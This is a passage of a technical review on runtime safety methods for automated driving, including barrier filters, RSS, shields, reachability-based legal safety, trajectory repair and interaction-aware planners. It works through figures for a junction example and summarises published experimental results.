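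−4 − 1.8a ≥ −2, or a ≤ −1.11 m/s².

If the planned acceleration is 1 m/s², the filter makes the car brake at 1.11 m/s² instead. It does not change a planned deceleration of 1.5 m/s².

Finding a suitable *h* is difficult. The simple function above can require harder braking than the car is able or allowed to deliver. Ames and colleagues therefore derived a more complicated function for cruise control that respects a braking limit of a quarter of gravitational acceleration, about 2.5 m/s². In simulation, the car then started braking earlier and kept its distance throughout. They left open how to construct such functions in general, so an engineer who wants a filter for a junction has to design a function specifically for it.

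### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Neither method specifies what a driver owes to other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at the driving-technology company Mobileye, turned the duty of care in tort law into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They accept that a car boxed in on all sides can't stop the others from hitting it. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, and that there would be no accidents if everyone followed it.

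The best-known part of RSS is the minimum distance to the car in front:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The formula covers a bad but plausible case. The car in front, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max. The car behind, at speed v_r, accelerates at *a* throughout its response time ρ and only then brakes, at b_min. Take v_r = 15 m/s, v_f = 10 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The distance is

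7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 6.25 = 33.5 m.

If the actual distance is 30 m, the margin is −3.5 m and the situation counts as dangerous. RSS then prescribes a "proper response": the rear car may accelerate no harder than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. The safe distance depends heavily on the parameters. For example, raising b_min to 6 m/s² reduces it to 22.8 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values.

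At junctions, RSS follows the principle that "right-of-way is given, not taken". A car with priority must still brake if another driver clearly isn't going to yield, which prevents some accidents. However, *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) objects that RSS neither defines right of way nor specifies when it passes from one road user to another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also criticises RSS because its rules are not written in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences mechanically.

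RSS is less pessimistic than a worst-case game. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical foundations of RSS, points out that the safety proof for one car assumes that the others also act responsibly. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) extracts several rules from the original RSS paper, including one against waiting forever for a perfect gap, meaning a gap so large that the other car need not adjust at all. RSS thus allows a lane change after which the driver behind has to slow down a little. It is also more informative than other shields because it specifies which driver has to brake and how hard. But the proper response only ends a dangerous situation, and doesn't identify a change that would have made a blocked manoeuvre acceptable.

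### Guards and enforcers since 2025

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, August 2026) adds a guard to TFv6, a neural network that drives from camera, lidar and radar data. The guard has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule limits either the throttle and brake or the steering, and the guard replaces any command that breaks a limit with the nearest one that meets them all. For a red light, it computes the highest speed from which the car can still stop at the line, √(2 × braking rate × distance). With 8 m left and braking at 4 m/s², that is 8 m/s, so a car doing 10 m/s has to brake.

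The researchers ran the same network with and without the guard in CARLA, on 100 pairs of short routes with rare hazards. One route in each pair used familiar objects and layouts, and the other staged the same hazard with unfamiliar ones.

| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Clean completion, familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Clean completion, unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
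| Driving score, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Driving score, unfamiliar routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a minimum-speed infraction | 72.3% | 92.0% |

This is good evidence for the central claim about shields, because the researchers didn't change the network and the guard helped most where the network was weakest. However, the guard caused delays, and timeouts also rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. When the network steered into the oncoming lane, the guard's only acceptable command was to stop the car, which then stayed there until time ran out. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues write that the guard "cannot invent a safe trajectory the planner never proposed".

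A guard can also change the timing of a command. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an enforcer that can suppress a command, delay it or insert one of its own. The enforcer uses a hybrid automaton, a model that combines distinct modes, such as cruising and braking, with equations for continuous motion. In the test, a faulty cruise controller had to stay more than 10 m behind a car travelling at a steady 50 km/h. Without the enforcer, the controller's commands eventually broke this rule.

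The enforcer divided the distance into zones and allowed acceleration only beyond 100 m. It delayed an acceleration command from 1.00 to 1.29 seconds, when the distance reached 100 m. It inserted a cruise command at 5.22 seconds, suppressed another acceleration command at 9 seconds and inserted a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds. The distance was still more than 55 m when the run ended at 15 seconds. Handling each event took 4.67 milliseconds on average.

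A table in the paper lists each edit with the time, the distance and speed, the original command and its replacement. The delayed command amounts to a small repair, because accelerating was wrong at 1.00 seconds but acceptable 0.29 seconds later. However, Sarwar and colleagues tested only one sequence of commands, with a front car that never changed speed. The method also requires that a safe command is always available and that the automaton's future states can be computed, which is possible only for certain classes of automata.

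Cano Córdoba's thesis also contains a less pessimistic shield, for a car park with pedestrians. It allows an action if the action's chance of avoiding a collision is at least a set fraction of the best action's chance. If the fraction is 0.95 and the best action has a 90% chance, the shield allows any action with at least an 85.5% chance. The required chance is therefore lower when even the best action is risky, which Cano Córdoba calls somewhat unintuitive.

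The thesis compares this shield with automatic emergency braking in 20 simulated layouts. Average brake use, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 with the shield alone, 0.39 with emergency braking alone and 0.49 with both. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 1.00 m/s³ with emergency braking alone and 0.65 m/s³ with the shield alone. The average distance to pedestrians was about the same, at 4.07 m and 4.20 m. The ride seems to have been smoother with the shield, but the results varied so much between layouts that the evidence is weak. The thesis gives no collision rates.

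A monitor can also warn long before any single action is unsafe. *PROBGUARD* (Haoyu Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) monitors AI agents, including driving agents. It groups recorded situations into a limited number of states and counts how often each state follows another to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe. It intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. In driving simulations it predicted traffic-law violations and collisions up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. Each check took about 100 milliseconds, half of the 0.2-second planning cycle that Lin and colleagues used in their road tests. A low probability is a reason to slow down, but it doesn't identify which change would raise it.

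### What a shield returns at the junction

In the junction example, the other car is 40 m from the conflict area and travelling at 10 m/s, and the ego vehicle would clear the area after 3.6 seconds. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 7 m/s and is 14 m from entering the area and 25.2 m from clearing it. Suppose also that an engineer adds the one-second gap to the rules of Cano Córdoba's crossing shield and keeps its limits of 2 m/s².

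The shield has to allow for the other car accelerating, in which case it would arrive after 3.06 seconds instead of 4.0. Even at full acceleration, the ego vehicle needs 2.62 seconds to clear the area, which leaves a gap of 0.44 seconds. Accelerating was safe when the other car kept its speed, but this gap is too short. Coasting also fails, because after another half second at 7 m/s the ego vehicle would have 10.5 m left and need 12.25 m to stop. Braking is the only action that stays in the winning region, so the shield returns "brake".

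A guard can also log the name of the rule that caused the intervention, which helps engineers if the guard has a suitable rule. The guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues has no rule for yielding to other vehicles, and its obstacle rule applies only to objects already close to the planned path. As they describe it, a car still 40 m away on the crossing road would not trigger the obstacle rule.

The shield's winning region covers every combination of distances and speeds, so a program could search it for the nearest state in which accelerating would be allowed. If the other car were travelling at 10 m/s, it would have to be about 49 m away. If it were 40 m away, it would have to be travelling at about 7.4 m/s, or 7 m/s on the shield's grid. These figures would begin to explain why the shield brakes, but a shield normally uses the region only to pick an action and doesn't report them.

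Solving a barrier filter's quadratic program also yields a multiplier for each constraint, for which Ames and colleagues give explicit formulas. A multiplier of zero means that the constraint had no effect on the result. A positive multiplier measures how quickly the penalty on the correction would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. In the cruise-control example, the multiplier is about 1.17. The constraint includes the speed of the car in front, and if that car were travelling at 17 m/s instead of 16, the ego vehicle would only have to brake at 0.56 m/s² instead of 1.11. Software could report this, but the filter passes on only the braking command.

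Even a full report of these numbers would leave out the other driver's situation. The multiplier would be the same whether or not the driver in front could safely speed up. The winning region includes a state in which the crossing car is travelling at 7 m/s, but the opponent in the game chooses that car's speed, and the ego vehicle has no action for requesting 7 m/s.

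## Reachable sets and trajectory repair: assume the worst that is lawful and fix one's own plan

The crossing shield brakes because the other car might accelerate, but its model leaves out the legal limits on what that car may do. These limits narrow the possibilities considerably. In a town, a driver may accelerate to 50 km/h but not to 120, and may brake hard but not swerve into oncoming traffic. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has built a family of checks on this idea, and other groups have adopted it. The ego vehicle must be safe whatever the others lawfully do, and must always have an escape manoeuvre available. If its own plan breaks a traffic rule, software changes the plan. This method produces a trajectory for the next few seconds, whereas a shield returns a single action.

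### Everything the other car may lawfully do

Every traffic situation is different, so engineers cannot check them all in advance. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, proposed that the car check each plan while it drives. The car predicts the occupancy of every other road user, meaning all the ground they might cover. It does the same for itself, the ego vehicle, with an allowance for sensor noise and disturbances. The plan is safe if the ego vehicle's occupancy never overlaps anyone else's. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated the method in test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

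The occupancy comes from a reachable set, which contains all the states a vehicle could be in at time *t*:

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, and u(τ) ∈ U and x(τ) ∈ X at every moment τ up to t }.

Here *x* is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, and *u* is its input, such as its acceleration. X₀ contains every starting state that fits the sensor readings, and U and X contain the inputs and states that the designer considers possible. Exact reachable sets take too long to compute, so the software uses slightly larger sets that are certain to contain them.

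The set-based prediction in Koschi's *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (2021) covers every movement of other traffic participants that is both physically possible and lawful. Koschi argues that if the software considers only what other drivers will most likely do, the ego vehicle may cause a collision when one of them does something unusual. If it considers everything that is physically possible, the ego vehicle cannot even pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because that car could always swerve.

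Koschi's thesis includes the paper that gives this idea its fullest test. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*, call their requirement legal safety. Write L(t) for all the ground that others could lawfully occupy at time *t*, Q for everything off the road, and occ(x(t)) for the ground under the ego vehicle. The car then has to satisfy

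occ(x(t)) ∩ (L(t) ∪ Q) = ∅ at all times,

so it may never touch ground that belongs to either set.

To compute L(t), the software starts with everything the others could physically do and removes what a rule forbids. In the 2020 version, vehicles may not drive backwards, leave the road, change into an oncoming lane, or exceed the speed limit multiplied by a "speeding factor" that the user can set above 1. They must also keep a safe distance when they follow the ego vehicle or merge in front of it. Pedestrians must stay off the road except at crossings, but the software allows for someone walking towards the road to cross it and for someone walking alongside it to step onto its edge.

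If the designers forget a rule when working in this order, the set stays larger than it needs to be, so the ego vehicle drives more cautiously but no less safely. The guarantee holds only if the sensors detect every relevant road user in view, with a known limit on the measurement error.

The program must also be correct. Rounding errors occasionally left Cano Córdoba's shield without a safe strategy. In *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi (2019) proved an occupancy prediction correct using Isabelle, software that checks mathematical proofs. To handle rounding errors, Rizaldi then replaced the prediction's exact numbers with intervals wide enough to cover them.

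### The junction when the other car may accelerate

In the junction example, suppose that the other car, 40 m from the conflict area at 10 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², and that it will keep to a limit of 50 km/h. It could then have travelled the following distances:

| Time | Full braking | Constant speed | Full acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6.0 m | 10 m | 11.5 m |
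| 2 s | 6.3 m | 20 m | 25.3 m |
| 3 s | 6.3 m | 30 m | 39.2 m |
| 4 s | 6.3 m | 40 m | 53.0 m |

After three seconds, the set is 33 m long. Because it grows this quickly, the method checks only a short piece of the intended plan at a time.

The other vehicle could lawfully reach the conflict area in 3.1 seconds, rather than the 4.0 seconds in the constant-speed forecast. If it exceeded the speed limit, it could arrive in 2.8 seconds. At 3.1 seconds the ego vehicle would still need another half-second to leave the area, so the software can no longer rule out a crash. The case for the veto is stronger because the margin for the one-second gap falls from −0.6 to −1.5 seconds.

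Speeding up to leave in 3.0 seconds would still avoid a collision, though by less than a tenth of a second. If the designer assumes the other car may exceed the speed limit by 10%, it could arrive in 2.9 seconds, and this repair would fail. To keep the full one-second gap against every lawful arrival, the ego vehicle, travelling at 7 m/s with 25.2 m to cover, would have to accelerate at about 5 m/s² and would be doing more than 60 km/h by the end.

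A designer can avoid such demands by using two forecasts. In *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge*, Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff (2025) consider a single most likely trajectory enough for planning the intended motion, but recommend the full set for finding an escape. Speeding up at the junction then passes the check, because it keeps a one-second gap to the other vehicle's expected arrival and avoids a collision even if that vehicle arrives as early as it lawfully can.

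Right-of-way rules affect the result by shrinking the other car's predicted set. If the other car had to give way and the prediction included this duty, its set would end at the give-way line and the original crossing would pass. If the other car has priority, its set runs straight through the junction. Koschi lists intersection priorities among the rules that the thesis adds to set-based prediction, but the 2020 list has no such rule. With that list alone, the ego vehicle would hold back even when it had the right of way.

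### When another road user breaks the law

People speed and change lanes illegally, so a prediction that assumes lawful behaviour will sometimes be wrong. Koschi handles this by removing assumptions one at a time. When the software detects a car doing something the prediction excluded, it drops the corresponding rule for that car only and computes a larger set in the next planning cycle. A designer can also drop an assumption in advance, for example by assuming that any child near a school may run into the road.

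The correction comes one cycle late, however, so an escape that the software prepared under the old assumption may no longer work. A 2017 paper in Koschi's thesis therefore presents a way to find safety-critical passageways, the stretches of a trajectory on which the car would be at risk if someone broke a rule. At a junction, the passageway would run from the last point where the ego vehicle can still stop before the conflict area to the point where it has left that area. The planner penalises these stretches, so it prefers trajectories that keep them short.

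Hidden vehicles need similar treatment. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) place an imaginary vehicle at each relevant edge of the sensors' field of view. They give it a range of possible speeds and directions, and suggest a top speed of about 110% of the limit. At that speed, if the ego vehicle could see only 40 m of an empty crossing road with a 50 km/h limit, it would have to allow for a car arriving after 2.6 seconds. The method ignores hidden lanes without right of way, so it relies on unseen drivers in those lanes to give way.

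Pek and colleagues argue that legal safety is stronger than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because their sets contain every lawful behaviour, whereas under RSS the ego vehicle can still cause an accident when others behave unexpectedly. The contrast seems overstated, because neither guarantee holds when another driver does something the model excludes. Set-based prediction does, however, make those exclusions easier to find and remove.

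### An escape in every planning cycle

The worst lawful case would bring a car to a halt in most city traffic if its whole plan had to withstand it. Pek and colleagues avoid this by checking only as much of the plan as the car is about to use. An ordinary planner proposes an intended trajectory, based on any forecast it likes. The software then looks for two things:

- The next short piece of the intended trajectory must be free of collisions with the predicted sets.
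- A fail-safe trajectory must continue smoothly from the end of that piece and bring the car to a standstill in a safe place, again without touching the sets.

If it finds both in time, the car follows the new piece. Otherwise, the car stays on the last trajectory that passed, including the fail-safe part if the car gets that far.

The safety proof is by induction. The car starts parked in a safe place, where it can stay. Now suppose it is following a trajectory that has passed the check. If the next check succeeds, the car switches to a new trajectory that is safe against all lawful behaviour. If the check fails, the car keeps the old one, which already allows for everything other road users may lawfully do and ends at a standstill. Either way the car remains safe, and the same argument applies to the next cycle. Lercher and colleagues point out that safety therefore doesn't depend on a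 real-time guarantee for the planner. If the planner is late, the car keeps following the old trajectory.

Finding the fail-safe trajectory requires a second reachable set, for the ego vehicle. The software computes where the car could go, removes the areas that others might occupy, and searches backwards from safe stopping places for corridors through the remaining space. It tries the corridor with the most room first, and within it optimises the car's speed and then its steering.

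At the junction, suppose the ego vehicle's planner keeps proposing to cross at 7 m/s, with checks every 0.6 seconds. A fail-safe trajectory has to stop the car before the conflict area, braking at no more than 4 m/s², which takes 6.1 m from 7 m/s. The first check passes, because after 0.6 seconds the car will still be 9.8 m from the conflict area. The second check fails, because another 0.6 seconds would leave only 5.6 m. The car therefore starts to brake after 0.6 seconds, and about 2.5 m/s² is enough to stop it before the conflict area. By then it has followed the plan for 4.2 m, although it could never have completed the plan safely. If the other car had turned off in the meantime, the ego vehicle could have carried on without braking.

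Pek and colleagues tested the method offline on traffic they had recorded from a BMW 7 Series. Each check took 177 milliseconds on average, within the 0.6-second planning cycle. In one scene the ego vehicle was to turn left across a cycle lane and oncoming traffic. From 2.4 seconds onwards the software could not rule out a collision with an oncoming car before the cyclist had passed, so it stopped the ego vehicle at the edge of the intersection. After about three seconds the cyclist was clear, and the software allowed the turn ahead of the oncoming traffic.

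In another scene, a pedestrian looking at a phone walked into the road. The fail-safe trajectory slowed the car, which then drove on. The researchers had relaxed the rules for this pedestrian beforehand, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

They also ran both scenes with three different planners, one of which ignored all other road users. Even with that planner, the car never collided. It braked at up to 6 m/s² at the junction and waited there for less than 2 seconds. In the pedestrian scene it averaged 6.36 m/s, against 6.09 m/s with a planner that considered other road users. These results are good evidence that the safety layer works with a poor planner and need not slow traffic much. They only weakly support the paper's suggestion that the method could drastically reduce accidents, because the tests covered only these two scenes and a lane change, and people in a recording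 can't react to the ego vehicle.

### Repairing a plan that breaks a rule

A fail-safe trajectory keeps the car safe but may abandon the manoeuvre. Lin and colleagues try to change only the part of the original plan that leads to a violation. Their method uses two moments in the plan.

The time-to-violation (TV) is the time when the planned trajectory first breaks the rule. For a basic statement, it is the first time step when the statement is false, or infinity if it never is. For "A and B" it is the earlier of the two times, and for "A or B" the later. In the junction example, the ego vehicle is in the conflict area from 2.0 to 3.6 seconds and the other car is due at 4.0 seconds. The time-to-violation is 3.0 seconds, because from then on the other car is due within a second while the ego vehicle is still in the area.

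The time-to-comply (TC) is the latest moment at which the car can leave its planned trajectory and still obey the rule:

TC = max { k ≤ TV : the car can follow the plan until k and still comply afterwards },

or minus infinity if there is no such moment. With braking limited to 4 m/s², the ego vehicle has to start braking after 1.1 seconds at the latest. If it can accelerate at 3 m/s², it can wait until 1.3 seconds and still leave the conflict area in time. The time-to-comply is the later of the two, 1.3 seconds. By then it is too late to brake, so the repair sends the car across first. Changing the plan as late as possible can therefore remove the more cautious option, at least with these limits.

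Lin and colleagues find the repair in several steps:

1. **Abstraction.** Before the car drives, software breaks each rule into propositions, which are statements that are true or false for a whole trajectory. The stop-line rule becomes "1 or 2 or 3 or 4 or 5". Proposition 2 says that the stop line stays ahead of the car throughout, and proposition 5 that the car has already stopped for the required time.
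2. **Proposal.** A SAT solver, a program that searches for combinations of true and false that satisfy a logical formula, suggests which propositions to make true. It first tries those with robustness closest to zero, because these are probably the easiest to change.
3. **Cut-off.** The software works out how late the car could still carry out the proposal by full braking, full acceleration, full steering or holding its speed. The latest of these times estimates the time-to-comply, and the repair starts there.
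4. **Reachability check.** From the cut-off, the software computes the specification-compliant reachable set. This contains every state that the ego vehicle can reach while carrying out the proposal and avoiding collisions. If the set becomes empty, the proposal is impossible. The solver then rules it out and suggests another.
5. **Optimisation.** The software picks a corridor through the set and computes a smooth trajectory inside it.
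6. **Recheck.** The rule monitor evaluates the finished trajectory, and the car uses it only if it passes.

The recheck is necessary because the sets are again slightly too large, so the ego vehicle's set may contain states that break the rule. An oversized set for another car only adds caution.

The first step also makes the rule slightly stricter. "Always (A or B)" allows a car to satisfy A at first and B later, whereas "(always A) or (always B)" requires it to stay with one of them, so the solver may miss valid repairs. Lin and colleagues recover some of these repairs by not enforcing the chosen proposition between the cut-off and the time-to-violation. In the junction example, this lets the ego vehicle pass through the conflict area early, provided it is out again after 3.0 seconds.

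The solver can also propose something the car cannot do. In a stop-line case, its first proposal concerned where the line had been a moment earlier, which the car could no longer change. The solver discarded that proposal and produced another, to keep the line ahead of the car, which led to a full stop. If no proposal works, Lin and colleagues recommend a fail-safe trajectory or minimum-violation planning, which Censi and colleagues used with rulebooks.

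### The priority rule, from violation to stop

The test most relevant to right of way concerns the priority rule IN4. In a recorded German junction scene, the ego vehicle's original trajectory entered the conflict area without yielding to a car with priority. The rule's abstraction has 15 propositions. Several are true when the other car doesn't have priority for a particular combination of turning directions. Others are true when the other car never enters the conflict area, or when the ego vehicle never enters it, never makes the other car brake, or stays off the intersection altogether.

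The original plan would have violated the rule after 1.8 seconds. The solver first proposed that the ego vehicle never be in the conflict area or within half a second of entering it. Full braking could achieve this if it began no later than 1.0 second into the plan, so the software kept the first second and replaced the rest. The repair took 193 milliseconds, and the ego vehicle stopped and let the other car pass.

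Lin and colleagues compared repair with two methods that replan from scratch. The first encodes the rules as constraints in a mixed-integer optimisation problem, which combines continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices. The second generates many candidate trajectories, ranks them by an objective function and tests them in that order. In the priority case, the first method took 2,401 milliseconds and the second took 1,812. The second had to increase its number of candidates from 270 to 5,508 to find a solution.

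The researchers then ran all three methods on 150 recorded scenes in which a human driver had broken a rule, with that driver's car as the ego vehicle. The table shows how often each method found a compliant trajectory.

| Method | Several motorway rules | Stop line | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Replanning by mixed-integer optimisation | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
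| Replanning from sampled trajectories | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

Repair took 114.2 milliseconds on average. In over 96% of cases it took less than 200 milliseconds, the length of the planning cycle in the road tests. The SAT solver took only 0.03 milliseconds. Almost all the repair time was spent finding the cut-off, computing the reachable sets and optimising the trajectory.

The lead on the priority rule is large, but part of it comes from how Lin and colleagues set up the competing methods. Mixed-integer optimisation needs simple shapes, so they enclosed the conflict area in a larger polygon. They attribute that method's failures on this rule to the polygon, which left no feasible solution. A finer approximation might narrow the lead.

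The paper gives three reasons why repairs fail. First, some recorded scenes have no lawful trajectory from the starting state. Second, the stricter version of the rule sometimes excludes a repair that the original would allow. Third, the reachable sets are too large, so the optimiser may return a trajectory that fails the recheck. This problem is worst for the priority rule, because the conflict area often lies at an angle to the ego vehicle's path and the sets fit it poorly. The paper doesn't report how many failures had each cause, so the 75.0% could be close to the best possible result or well short of it.

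In another experiment, the late cut-off did worse than starting the repair immediately in priority cases, which took 181 milliseconds instead of 117 and had a total jerk of 34.1 instead of 27.2. The late cut-off did help with the other rules. Lin and colleagues leave the best choice of starting point to future work.

They also tested the method in closed loop, where each repair affects what happens next. In the CARLA simulator, they used a planner that accounted for speed limits and traffic lights but not for stop lines or yielding on left turns. It repeatedly produced illegal trajectories, which the software repaired. In one run the car waited at the stop line for 3 seconds, and in another it yielded to a vehicle before completing a left turn.

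Lin and colleagues tested only the stop-line rule on a real vehicle, a Volkswagen Multivan called EDGAR. The van stopped just before the line and stayed there for about 5 seconds instead of the required 3, because processing the sensor data slowed down the system. The test shows that the method can run on a car, but a stop line is stationary, and they report no road test of the priority rule, which depends on forecasting another driver.

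That forecast is much simpler than a set of lawful behaviours. In the 150 scenes, the software used the other cars' recorded trajectories, and in CARLA it predicted that each car would keep its current acceleration. A repaired trajectory therefore obeys the priority rule only if the other car roughly follows the forecast. The fail-safe trajectory has to cover the cases where it doesn't.

### Only the ego vehicle's plan can change

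Some propositions for IN4 are about the other car. For example, if that car never entered the conflict area, the ego vehicle could not endanger it there. The SAT solver could in principle return this change, just as it returned a change to the past at the stop line. But the manoeuvres listed for the cut-off are all the ego vehicle's own, and the optimiser computes only the ego vehicle's inputs and treats the other car's predicted trajectory as fixed.

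At the junction, repair can therefore resolve the 0.6-second shortfall only by making the ego vehicle speed up or wait. It cannot find the solutions in which the other car slows to 8.7 m/s or each car contributes 0.3 seconds. Set-based prediction doesn't supply these solutions either. A lawful driver may slow down, so the set includes 8.7 m/s, but it also includes 50 km/h, and the ego vehicle has to plan for both. If the ego vehicle cannot speed up, it has to wait, even if the other driver would have made room. To account for how the other driver will respond, repair needs a model of that response, as prediction-based planners have.

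Within these limits, repair returns the violated rule, the time of the violation, the propositions that have to change and a trajectory that has passed a final check, whereas a veto only rejects the plan. Lin and colleagues consider the solver's propositions interpretable because an engineer can see how the search ended, though whether this amounts to an explanation is a separate question.

### SANDRA: checking a language model's decisions

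Some researchers use large language models to choose driving manoeuvres from a written description of the scene. Because these models handle vehicle dynamics poorly and sometimes produce false information, *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) checks their choices with reachability analysis. The language model ranks a few combinations of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". Software translates each combination into a temporal-logic formula, adds the traffic rules, and computes the states that the ego vehicle could reach while satisfying both. It accepts the first combination for which this set of states stays non-empty over the whole planning period. If no combination passes, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

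SANDRA checks for traffic-rule compliance using each road user's most likely trajectory, and for collisions using the full set-based prediction.

In tests on 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of the language model's top three suggestions was safe in 99.8% of cases. These tests covered less than the method is meant to guarantee, because the researchers checked the suggestions against the recorded trajectories of other vehicles and left out the formal traffic rules, which many of the human drivers had broken. Adding three traffic rules to the model's instructions made its first suggestion safe only slightly more often, so the researchers kept the rules in the formal check.

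In one case, the ego vehicle was approaching a junction with traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, behind another vehicle, and its user had told it to drive faster. OpenAI's GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane, then moving into that lane at a steady speed, and finally slowing down in its own lane. The first two suggestions led to empty reachable sets because of predicted collisions. Slowing down was safe against every predicted movement of the other vehicles, but it could not satisfy all the traffic rules, because the ego vehicle was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbids that without good reason. The software rejected all three suggestions and brought the car to a standstill on a fail-safe trajectory. The researchers count following such a trajectory as a good reason for braking abruptly.

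## Prediction-based planners: act on how other drivers are likely to respond

A check against everything another driver may lawfully do does not account for what that driver will probably do, which is often to make room. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* points out that cars slow down when another car starts nudging into their lane. A planner that treats other cars as moving obstacles does not account for this response. According to *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, such planners are physically safe, but their driving is defensive and hard for others to interpret.

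In the worst case, uncertainty about other road users grows so large that the car doesn't move at all. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, describe this as the "robot freezing problem", which leaves robots in deadlock. Esterle (2021), in *Formalizing and Modeling Traffic Rules Within Interactive Behavior Planning*, notes that most planning algorithms ignore interaction, and connects this to how often human drivers have to take over test vehicles, especially in dense traffic.

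The ego vehicle's approach to a junction changes what the other driver does, so the planner cannot rely on a single fixed prediction of that driver's motion. Prediction-based planners try to use this influence.

### Forecast first, then plan

In the simplest arrangement, a neural network forecasts several possible trajectories for each road user and gives each trajectory a probability. The planner then scores its own options against these forecasts. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) uses a planner of this type. It builds a tree of possible motions and picks the motion with the best weighted score for factors such as time to collision, comfort and distance to the goal.

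Farid and colleagues also write that these networks "frequently mispredict", partly because human behaviour is random and partly because the training data are finite. They propose a detector that ignores harmless errors. If the network expected a car to go straight on, the detector should raise an alarm when the car turns into the ego vehicle's lane, but need not when it turns away from that lane.

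To tell the two apart, the detector draws a sample of predicted costs and checks where the actual cost ranks among them. If it draws 60 and raises an alarm only when the actual cost is at least as high as all of them, the chance of an alarm when that cost is outside the worst 5% of the forecast is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The corresponding limit on missed alarms is 95.4%, too high to be useful, because the two limits always add up to 100%. In tests on recorded driving, the detector kept both error rates low, and each check took less than 0.1 milliseconds. However, it can detect a bad forecast only once the other driver has started to depart from it, so the car still needs an escape route.

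### Planning through the other driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made the forecast depend on the plan. They give the human driver a reward function R_H, which covers what drivers want, and assume that the driver responds to the ego vehicle's actions *u* with the actions *h* that maximise it:

h*(x, u) = argmax over h of R_H(x, u, h),

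where *x* is the current state of both cars. The ego vehicle then chooses

u* = argmax over u of R_E(x, u, h*(x, u)).

The second formula contains the first, so the planner accounts for the human's reaction before it acts. On Sadigh and colleagues' poster, a planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind the human's car, while one that uses the response model merges ahead because the model predicts that the human will brake.

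Some of the resulting behaviour looks like communication, although nobody programmed any signals. The car blocks two lanes to get a driver to switch to a third, or backs up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver goes first. A user study suggested that real people respond as intended. The same method will also make the car push in wherever people tend to give way, unless R_E discourages this.

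People don't optimise perfectly, so the model gives each human action a probability proportional to exp(R_H), where R_H is the action's reward. If a driver can only yield or go on, and yielding is worth 2.2 units more, the model gives yielding a probability of 90%. If the true difference is 1.2 units, the probability is 77%, so small errors in the reward function can matter a lot.

Later work treats both drivers as players in a game. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone decides at once and nobody can do better by changing only their own action. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first, knowing how the follower will react. Such games take a lot of computation to solve when positions and speeds vary continuously. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) splits the problem into a long-term strategic game with simplified vehicle motion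 and a short-term tactical game with realistic motion. The value of the strategic game guides the tactical one, so the car can look further ahead and still plan in real time.

Another problem is that many planners consider only one other vehicle at a time. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a graph of who affects whom to select the few road users that need to be in the game. They report less unnecessary waiting and yielding than with pairwise games in simulated intersection crossings.

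### Plans with a branch for each future

A planner can also benefit from prediction without betting on a single forecast. Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, starts from the fact that a typical system makes a new plan about ten times a second. It executes only the first 0.1 seconds of a trajectory that may be 10 seconds long, and by the time it would reach the rest it knows more. Da therefore replaces the trajectory with a strategy, a tree whose branches cover different futures. The strategy has to meet two conditions:

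- **Causality.** Two branches may separate only after the futures they belong to have visibly separated, plus a delay for sensing.
- **Safety.** Each branch must avoid collisions in its own future, but not in the others.

The proof that this is enough assumes that the tree contains the real future and that the sensors keep working. Until the car can tell which future is real, all the branches that are still possible are identical, so the car is already on the right one.

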